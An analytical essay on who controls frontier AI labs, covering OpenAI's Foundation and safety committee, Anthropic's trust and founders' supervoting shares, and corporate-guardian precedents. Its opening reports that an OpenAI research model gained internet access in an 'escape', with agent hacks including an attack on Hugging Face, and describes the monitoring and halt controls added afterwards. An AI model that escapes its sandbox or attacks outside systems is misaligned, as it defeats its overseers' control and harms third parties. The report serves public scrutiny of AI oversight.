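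OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the first such escape since OpenAI had introduced new precautions.

OpenAI has not made clear who ordered these pauses. In its August statement it wrote only "we" and did not mention the committee or the Foundation. The company also announced the September pause, and a spokesperson said training would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). The public record does not appear to show whether Altman, his research chief or the committee made that decision. The committee's one announced role after the attack was to oversee OpenAI's investigation of it.

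The pauses therefore do not show that anyone restrained Altman. He seems to have been willing to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The committee may still have pressed him in private, or he may have stopped because he expected pressure from it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing when it informed the committee and what the committee decided.

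The pauses do show that OpenAI will accept substantial expense and delay when its own managers are alarmed. The company wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. Written rules seem to have mattered too, because the company told Axios that its framework required it to slow work on Astra. A chief executive who had agreed to such a rule might find it awkward to ignore, even if nobody could force him to follow it.

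### A year of oversight

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 of the conditions. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant" and had doubts about, or could not yet judge, the other four. One of those four required a second Foundation-only director, and Christiano's appointment met it. Even these critics found no clear breach, but their grades show that outsiders can check very little.

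The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition's most practical complaint is that it found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give grants but still had no chief executive. At Musk's trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation has no oversight role.

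If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation could do something about it. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. The Foundation, which plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year, could also hire its own investigators. Responsibility for any lack of staff therefore lies at least partly with the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

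The coalition also worries about enforcement. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and European law. Breaking it can bring penalties under California law, but it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It mainly covers released models, and it covers internal use only for some risks, such as a model circumventing oversight. The attack on Hugging Face happened before the model involved was released.

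Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business. That comparison is fair, and the attorneys general deserve much of the credit. But if the Foundation did not use its powers, it would restrain Altman little more than it would have under the earlier plans.

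OpenAI's defense is largely technical. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models with tools. According to Newsroom America, research chief Mark Chen called the attacks accidents and attributed them to a few models and to flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped.

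These changes probably make another escape less likely, or at least easier to notice. They give OpenAI's managers more control over its models, but that doesn't by itself give the Foundation more control over the managers. A system that can stop any job in 35 seconds restrains the chief executive only if someone he cannot overrule can order a stop.

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. If the committee had to approve each document, it would get regular information about training and a natural point at which to refuse. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risks.

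### OpenAI's own share listing

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It had filed initial paperwork by July 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. Aguilar and Bracy say the listing could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion. They want the US securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public.

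A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares are separate from the shares OpenAI would sell. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. OpenAI may still seek the looser terms that Fried foresees. The Foundation would have to consent to any reduction in its powers, but nine of the 11 people deciding would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

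## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Two groups elect Anthropic's seven directors, whereas OpenAI's Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and the company's seven co-founders have had enough votes to elect the other three since it listed its shares in November 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, therefore has a say over three board seats, including his own, but no vote on the other four.

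### The trustees

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it planned for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits.

The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed the final prospectus for its share sale. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

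Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Anthropic can appoint her because a controlled company does not need an independent committee. The notice requirement gives management time to argue against a candidate but no power to veto one.

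Trustees cannot profit from Anthropic's shares, but they can take a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might want to work at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who hire its executives, though no public evidence suggests that the prospect of this job affected what Cuéllar did as a trustee.

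The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI and its effects on society. They cannot set strategy or run the company day to day, according to the registration statement cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic does not need their approval to release a model.

How the trustees could block a decision is less obvious. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German translation, describes a trust that can stop important company decisions and whose terms are undisclosed. The charter in force before the listing suggests an indirect route. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this was meant to let the trust's directors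 vote against those steps. On that reading, the trustees can learn about a plan and choose directors who oppose it, but only the directors can block it.

Directors elected by the Trust also hold both seats on the board's safety and risk committee. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

### How the trust gained a majority

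Morley and colleagues designed the trust to elect more directors over time. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says Anthropic had promised the trust a board majority by September 2027. The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and on April 14 Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority.

That majority lasted only until May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's four directors, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by October 7. Its remaining directors were Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected.

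The vacancy left the trust's directors with only three of the board's six votes for months, although the trust had the right to choose most of the board. At the time, the charter let the chief executive break a tied vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the three trust-elected directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Amodei could have decided the matter himself.

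The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay. Kreps probably left over a conflict of interest, according to loops, and directors without such conflicts must be hard to find when so many large companies buy or sell AI. The trust also had only three of its five trustees from August until Stubbs joined. But choosing directors is the trustees' main job, and the empty board seat left them without the majority that the trust was created to provide.

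Kingston answers "kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. One reason for caution is that the trust needs an additional approval for one of its four seats, a condition Zinner found in the final prospectus. If somebody friendly to the chief executive can withhold that approval, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

### Five classes of shares

Until the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders. As a result, the company has five classes of common stock.

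| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote a share, with 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
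| F | A company owned by the seven founders, one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

"General matters" include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of those directors and preferred shareholders elected the third. The founders' vote now decides all three, so outside investors can no longer fill a seat by themselves.

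Class A and Class N shares offer the same financial return. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google 13.4%, all or mostly in Class N, so two of the largest outside owners have almost no say in general votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares normally become Class A and gain votes. This would dilute the voting power of other Class A holders but not that of the founders, who keep 50.1% of the vote regardless of how many shares there are. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into its own charitable fund.

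The founders' votes also don't depend on their wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the controlling share is voted. The arrangement ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share, so five would have to leave.

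### If every public shareholder opposed the founders

Suppose Amodei's board seat comes up for election and shareholders cast 1,000 votes. The founders' one Class F share carries 501 of them, and all the Class A shares carry the other 499. If every Class A vote went to a rival candidate, Amodei would still win by two votes.

In practice his margin would be wider, because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The founders' Class A shares together make up roughly 10% of the company. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, and this would be true even of someone who bought every Class A share on the market.

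Public shareholders can win only if the founders disagree with each other. A majority of the founders decides how Class F votes, so with all seven taking part, the Amodeis need two of the other five for a majority. If no majority agrees, Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against Amodei, Class F splits the same way and he loses by about 600 votes to 400.

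Such a deadlock is unlikely on a yes-or-no question, because if all seven founders vote, at least four will be on the same side. They could split evenly only if someone abstained or left. Their votes give Amodei's co-founders more formal power over him than any outside investor has. Four founders who had lost faith in him could vote him off the board, but only the directors can dismiss him as chief executive.

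### If four directors wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trust has filled its four board seats, and those four directors want to replace Amodei while the other three want to keep him. If Anthropic follows the ordinary Delaware rules, four directors are enough to hold a valid meeting and win the vote. Amodei would immediately lose his job as chief executive but remain a director, and the founders could keep re-electing him to the board.

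With only three trust-elected directors in office, as in the summer of 2026, an attempt to dismiss Amodei would probably fail. Three directors are too few for a valid meeting of a seven-seat board, so the other three could prevent a vote by staying away. If they attended, the vote would be tied. Amodei would presumably have too great a conflict of interest to break the tie, but he would not need to, because a tied motion fails.

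Anthropic's registration statement generally lets the trust remove the directors it elects. If the trustees thought Amodei's dismissal was a mistake, they could replace the directors responsible with others who would bring him back. They could also replace directors who refused to dismiss him, subject to the extra approval for one seat. If the trustees decide such questions by majority, as they do when they appoint a trustee, three of the four in office at the listing could determine whether Amodei kept his job.

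The founders could not outvote the board, because they have no vote on the trust's directors and shareholders cannot appoint a chief executive themselves. They might try to pass a bylaw in advance that requires, say, five directors to agree to a dismissal. Delaware law allows bylaws to set a higher requirement like this, so the trust's four seats give it much less power unless Anthropic's charter prevents such a change.

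The founders' strongest response would be to remove the trust's power altogether. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees do this together. The founders' 50.1% would then presumably be enough to elect the whole board, and the new directors could reappoint Amodei. Employees who wanted him back might therefore be able to vote with the founders, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 before the board gave in.

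The same vote could also protect the trust. If the founders need the employees' agreement, employees who thought the directors were right could refuse it and let the dismissal stand. Their choice would depend largely on what the directors told them. OpenAI's directors lost their staff's support partly because they would not explain their decision, and if Anthropic's board made the same mistake, it would give the founders the votes they needed.

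Suppliers would have influence over Anthropic even without votes. The company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner lists contract terms that govern when Anthropic can draw financing from its suppliers and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He cautions that the existence of these terms does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But a new chief executive would have to reassure suppliers quickly and persuade Anthropic's researchers to stay.

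### Who can end the trust

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a clause from an earlier charter that let either of two coalitions of shareholders overrule the trust. The first required a large majority of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A preferred shares, and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred shares. Reports before the listing often mentioned only the second, which could be any shareholders with 85% of all general votes, not counting the trust's own.

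The first route needed the founders' agreement, and the second may have needed it too. The founders held roughly 10% of the company at the listing, but the 85% threshold counted only voting shares, of which they held a larger proportion. If that proportion was above 15%, the other shareholders could not have used the second route without them.

By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its charter. The new version required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, to convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares. Any means of bypassing the trustees therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement, as loops presumed. An unpublished voting agreement between the company and the trust might also limit whom the trustees could appoint.

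The listing again changed what it takes to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz says the founders and the employees must now cooperate, but exactly how many votes they need is less clear. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes Class E as carrying votes on specified protections. These accounts are consistent if the trust is one of the things that the employees' votes protect.

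Some arithmetic shows how much the founders' new share matters under almost any rule. Suppose that ending the trust still took 85% of general votes, and that Class F counted. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, who have 49.9 between them:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70

If Class F counts, the founders would need about 70% of Class A votes, including their own, to reach 85% of the general votes. Class A holders could not reach even 50% without the founders, so any requirement of more than half the general votes gives the founders a veto over ending the trust.

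This reverses the purpose of the kill switch. Fortune reported in June that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of the switch, but investors now seem unable to use it unless the founders agree. The trustees are better protected from shareholders who want faster profits but more vulnerable to the people who run the company.

### What the trustees have done

The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. The directors it has chosen have run large organizations or worked in government, and the current trustees have similar backgrounds. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trust's fields of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

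Such people may be good at judging whether a chief executive is honest or a company is well run, which was the issue at OpenAI in 2023. They are less able to judge on their own whether a new model is dangerous, because they need technical advice, and people who work for Amodei have much of the relevant knowledge.

The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability that the company offered only to selected organizations in April 2026. This is the best sign that the trustees take part in decisions about particular models, but it does not show that they restrained Amodei. Nothing public suggests that he wanted a wider release and gave way, and he may have welcomed support for a decision he had already made.

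The trustees' part in another decision, the February 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is harder to establish. The policy sets out how Anthropic matches its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and it changed in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Anthropic had said it needed disinterested trustees for situations close to this one, in which a company rewrites its own safety rules under commercial pressure, so their opinion of the change would reveal a good deal about them. The trust was working as intended if they supported the change after a careful review, but critics have a strong case if the trustees kept quiet about their doubts or heard about the change late.

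Neither the trustees nor the directors they elected are known to have overruled Amodei on something he wanted. This is limited evidence that the trust is a weak check on him, because Anthropic expected intervention to be rare and the trust has been entitled to elect a majority of the board for less than a year. The trust's failure to fill an empty board seat for months is stronger evidence, because filling it did not require a crisis or a quarrel with management.

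### Is the trust powerless?

Critics doubted that the trust had real power well before the founders had their special share, and they objected to the secrecy of its terms. The prospectus for the listing partly resolves the secrecy complaint by setting out who elects which directors. The listing has also given one group of shareholders a much larger role in any attempt to overrule the trust.

The defenders' best reply is that a body can have real power even if others can override it. A US president's veto usually stands, for example, because Congress can seldom assemble the large majorities needed to override it. The trust's directors could likewise dismiss Amodei in an afternoon. A new chief executive would then be in charge while the founders organized the employees, and the founders would have to explain in public why they were dismantling the safeguard they had created.

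A president's veto has little force when a single disciplined party has enough seats to override it every time, and the trust is vulnerable in a similar way. Anthropic's founders have worked together for years, and they hired the employees whose votes they may need. Unless a substantial part of the staff would side with the trustees in a dispute, the trustees have little more independence than the founders choose to allow.

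The trust will probably be strongest after the founders have gone. Its Class T share has no expiry date. According to KSL, once Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This makes it harder for shareholders to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. A professional chief executive hired then could not rely on founders' votes and would answer to a board that the trustees mostly chose.

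Anthropic justifies the wait by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be right, and the founders' votes protect the company from investors who care less about safety. But those votes also protect Amodei, and nothing obliges the founders to leave before Anthropic builds the kind of system that worries Aschenbrenner. If he is right that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030, the trustees will probably have to deal with it while the founders still hold most of the votes.

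## Trusts and foundations that have overruled management at other companies

No mission guardian at a frontier lab has openly fought the chief executive since November 2023, so the labs offer little evidence of how guardians behave in a crisis. Some older companies have longer records. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave independent directors power over its social mission in 2000. A foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and a charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

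### Ben & Jerry's independent board

By 1999, the share price of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics, had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought all of its shares the next year. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to give its new subsidiary a board of 11 and to fill only two of the seats itself. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected one another, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director.

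Under the agreement, as Fried and Reiter describe it, the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance, operations and everything else, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors. The board could therefore block some decisions but could not replace the chief executive, for whom the whole staff worked.

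This arrangement sometimes worked. In 2008, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the plant open, according to a complaint the board later filed in court. Successes like this rarely become public, so the public record probably understates what guardians achieve.

### The Israeli licence

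Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and the territories it occupies since the late 1980s. In July 2020, Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Its chair, Anuradha Mittal, also ran a nonprofit that worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

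The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement, against the directors' wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had to send their own statement to NBC. Fried and Reiter doubt that the board had the authority to make the decision, because the company's articles call its mission "nonpartisan" and its listed priorities mostly concerned sustainability and philanthropy.

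Fried and Reiter put the immediate fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, or about 6%. Gioino reports a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. At least six states moved to sell their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion. New York's main state fund alone held $111 million.

Much of the fall probably had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the drop attributed it to rising commodity prices. The pension funds held less than 1% of the company. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but Reuters linked this to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, so the licence may have played some part.

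In June 2022, six months before Zinger's licence was due to expire, Unilever settled his lawsuit by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories. The directors' decision never took effect.

The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors embarrassed Unilever and got money from it, but they could not end the sales.

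### How the directors lost their seats

The settlement soon broke down. In November 2024, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing statements about Israel. In March 2025, Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, lost his job. The directors allege that Unilever ousted him for supporting the brand's activism, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Employees walked out in protest, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield later quit, but Stever did not return. If the directors are right, Unilever removed a chief executive for siding with the board, which had no power to keep him.

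Unilever had announced in 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and it completed the separation in December 2025. The new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws as it took over. It limited independent directors to nine years' service, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

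Because Magnum had not formally removed anyone, it avoided the rule that only independent directors could remove one another. The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the board's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the courts could find the term limit unlawful.

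Days later, the company named three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation that makes Ben & Jerry's charitable grants. The other co-founder, Ben Cohen, said the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they gave the company the governance that the merger agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation had already complained of losing its funding, although Magnum said it was committed to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

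Magnum accuses Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

### Were the board's powers resilient?

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student note in a New York University law journal, reaches a more favorable judgment. It finds that formal control, such as the independent directors' majority on the board, was "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the social mission and worked far better than contractual promises about how the company would behave. Mission statements, general veto rights and caps on investors' returns also gave little protection.

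When her note appeared in spring 2025, the independent directors had kept their majority for about 25 years. They lost it within a year, so their seats were less secure than they had looked. Her comparison may still be right, because the seats lasted a long time and Unilever did not take them away even in the four years after the licence decision.

Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a failure because they judge the guardians by results. The two accounts are compatible, since directors can keep their seats for decades and still lose the most important decision they make. Van den Hoek thinks the outcome was decided when Ben & Jerry's sold itself in 2000, and she advises founders with a social purpose to keep control. Fried and Reiter instead want investors to be able to remove the guardians, as Anthropic's original kill switch was meant to allow.

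### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces most of a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a majority of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2025, the company replaced its chief executive after its share price slumped. Mike Doustdar took over in August to revive sales of Wegovy, according to Deccan Herald.

The Foundation also wanted to change the board more extensively than the directors did. They proposed to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. Fortune (2025) describes a dispute over the pace of change. On October 21, the chair, Helge Lund, announced that the two sides could not agree and that the company would hold a special shareholder meeting. He, his deputy and five other independent directors would not stand for election.

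The meeting took place 24 days later, on November 14. Seven of the 12 directors left. The four elected by employees stayed, as did Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's holding company. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair, became chair of Novo Nordisk. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, according to BioPharma Dive.

The Foundation succeeded partly because nobody doubted that it would win a vote. The departing directors explained their decision by citing its "control of the majority of votes" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The Foundation also had an experienced replacement ready, and the chief executive stayed in his job. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had no settled successor when they dismissed Altman.

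However, the Foundation did not restrain the chief executive. Sørensen said his first task was to support Doustdar and his managers, according to Novo Nordisk. The intervention shows that a foundation can quickly replace the people who supervise a chief executive, which would be useful if they were too deferential. But the Foundation used this power to speed up commercial change, not to make the company give up profit for the public good. The Foundation also put the same person in charge of the company's board and the body that oversees it.

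### Hershey's trust and the attorney general

The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in The Hershey Company, appoints all its directors and uses the income to support a school. In 2002, the trustees planned to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them, arguing that a sale would hurt the local community, and they abandoned the plan.

In this case the trustees were the ones pursuing money, and a public official restrained them. They had a defensible reason to sell, since their duty is to the school and its pupils, not to the town. The case shows that a trust with nearly complete control of a company may still have to answer to the state, whose aims may differ from the trust's purpose.

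State attorneys general could step in at the OpenAI Foundation in a similar way, but probably not at Anthropic's trust, which is not a charity. That protects Anthropic's trustees from political pressure, but also means no official could force them to act if they neglected the trust's purpose.

### Owners that need the profits

Fried and Reiter argue that Novo Nordisk and Hershey are weak evidence of how guardians will behave at OpenAI. Hershey's trustees need the company to make money because its income pays for the trust's school. They would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals first. Hershey's directors must put shareholders first in any case, because Hershey is an ordinary Delaware company.

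The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four formal aims. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which the Foundation can achieve by keeping control and deterring takeovers. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which require a steady flow of cash from the company. Fried and Reiter think the same reasoning could apply to most other Danish companies controlled by foundations, such as the brewer Carlsberg.

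The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls to earn income from those it controls to pursue a social goal. Hershey is in the first group and OpenAI in the second. Some companies with a social goal, such as the clothing maker Patagonia, avoid conflict between that goal and investors' interest in profit because they have no outside investors. A frontier lab needs so much money that it can hardly do without them.

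This is a good reason not to expect OpenAI's or Anthropic's guardians to act as readily as Novo Nordisk's did. A foundation that removes directors over weak sales can expect other investors to sympathize, whereas guardians who delay a profitable model will usually cost investors money. But the objection is about motives, and the Novo Nordisk case still shows that guardians with undisputed votes and a successor ready can replace a board in weeks.

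### What carries over to a frontier lab

Ben & Jerry's experience is most relevant to bodies that can block decisions but cannot choose the chief executive. Its directors depended on an executive who worked for Unilever, even to publish their own decision. A lab's safety committee would have the same problem if it had no staff of its own and managers could delay or reinterpret its orders. OpenAI's committee is stronger because it belongs to the Foundation, which can replace the company's directors.

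The dispute also shows that the rules on who may serve as a guardian matter as much as the rules on removal, because a term limit or a new code of conduct can force out a whole board without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes, so the trust's directors are protected from this tactic only if the company's charter or the trust agreement forbids it. Guardians also need the right to go to court when someone breaks those rules, and Castel's ruling left Ben & Jerry's directors with only part of that right.

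Other features of these cases don't apply to frontier AI companies. Novo Nordisk keeps its patents and factories when directors leave, and Unilever could run an ice cream business without the independent directors' goodwill. A frontier lab's researchers can take their work to a rival, so those overseeing it need more support from the staff than the Novo Nordisk Foundation did.

Directors of an AI lab who want to stop a model's release until engineers fix its safeguards may need only a few weeks. Even if investors or founders later removed them, the engineers might already have finished the fix. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, wanted to end sales for good, so Unilever defeated them completely by reversing the decision before it took effect. A short delay would not help against a danger that no one yet knew how to fix.

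None of these companies was run by a founder with enough votes to choose directors. Unilever appointed the head of Ben & Jerry's, and Doustdar had just been promoted to run a company whose Foundation already held most of the votes. The companies' guardians never had to overrule a chief executive with the kind of support that Altman has among his staff or that Anthropic's founders have among shareholders.

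## What investors can do, and what they lose when founders hold the votes

A frontier lab spends so much on computing power that it needs investors' money, and investors can use that need to influence its chief executive. Their influence depends on the terms they accept. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive is a founder with most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot vote him out.

### Six ways to reach a chief executive

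| Tool | How it reaches the chief executive | What it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Shareholders elect directors, who can normally dismiss the chief executive | Whatever most voters want, usually profit |
| Board seats | An investor's director sees plans and budgets and votes on hiring and firing | Profit, and safety where an accident would be costly |
| Staged funding | Investors refuse the next round until the company changes course | Profit |
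| Computing power | A supplier that also owns shares delays or refuses capacity | The supplier's own business; safety only if the supplier cares about it |
| Lawsuits | A court can block a deal, award damages or force the company to disclose documents | Both, mainly by deterring dishonesty and self-dealing |
| Selling | A lower share price makes the chief executive poorer and new funding dearer | Whatever the sellers care about |

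Investors lose money if a lab's model causes a disaster that ruins the company, so they have some interest in safety. But they cannot lose more than they invested, and most of the harm from a large disaster would fall on people who own no shares. Investors therefore have reason to accept more risk than the public would.

Board seats can give investors control of an ordinary startup. Fan and Nguyen cite court cases in which the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60% of NetScaler, whose founder kept 3%, and another venture firm controlled a startup's board after acquiring more than 65% of its stock. Founders of leading AI labs have mostly avoided losing control to investors, probably because venture firms compete so hard to fund them.

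Venture investors usually invest in rounds. A company that disappoints them may have to sell its next shares at a lower price and accept a new board. This leverage can restrain a wasteful chief executive, but the legal scholar Gad Weiss, whom Fried and Reiter cite, warns that investors may also use it to make a lab give safety lower priority. He has a similar worry about technology companies that gain influence over AI startups. Microsoft had such influence over OpenAI in November 2023, and that influence helped the chief executive defeat the board.

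A stock market listing weakens staged funding because it brings in so much money at once. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion in June 2026, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). On the terms planned in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the new shareholders would supply 48% of all the money anyone had paid for the company's shares. In return they would get 4.2% of the shares and less than 1% of the votes (share counts in billions, with ten votes for each Class B share):

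0.556 ÷ (7.38 + 5.70 × 10) ≈ 0.009

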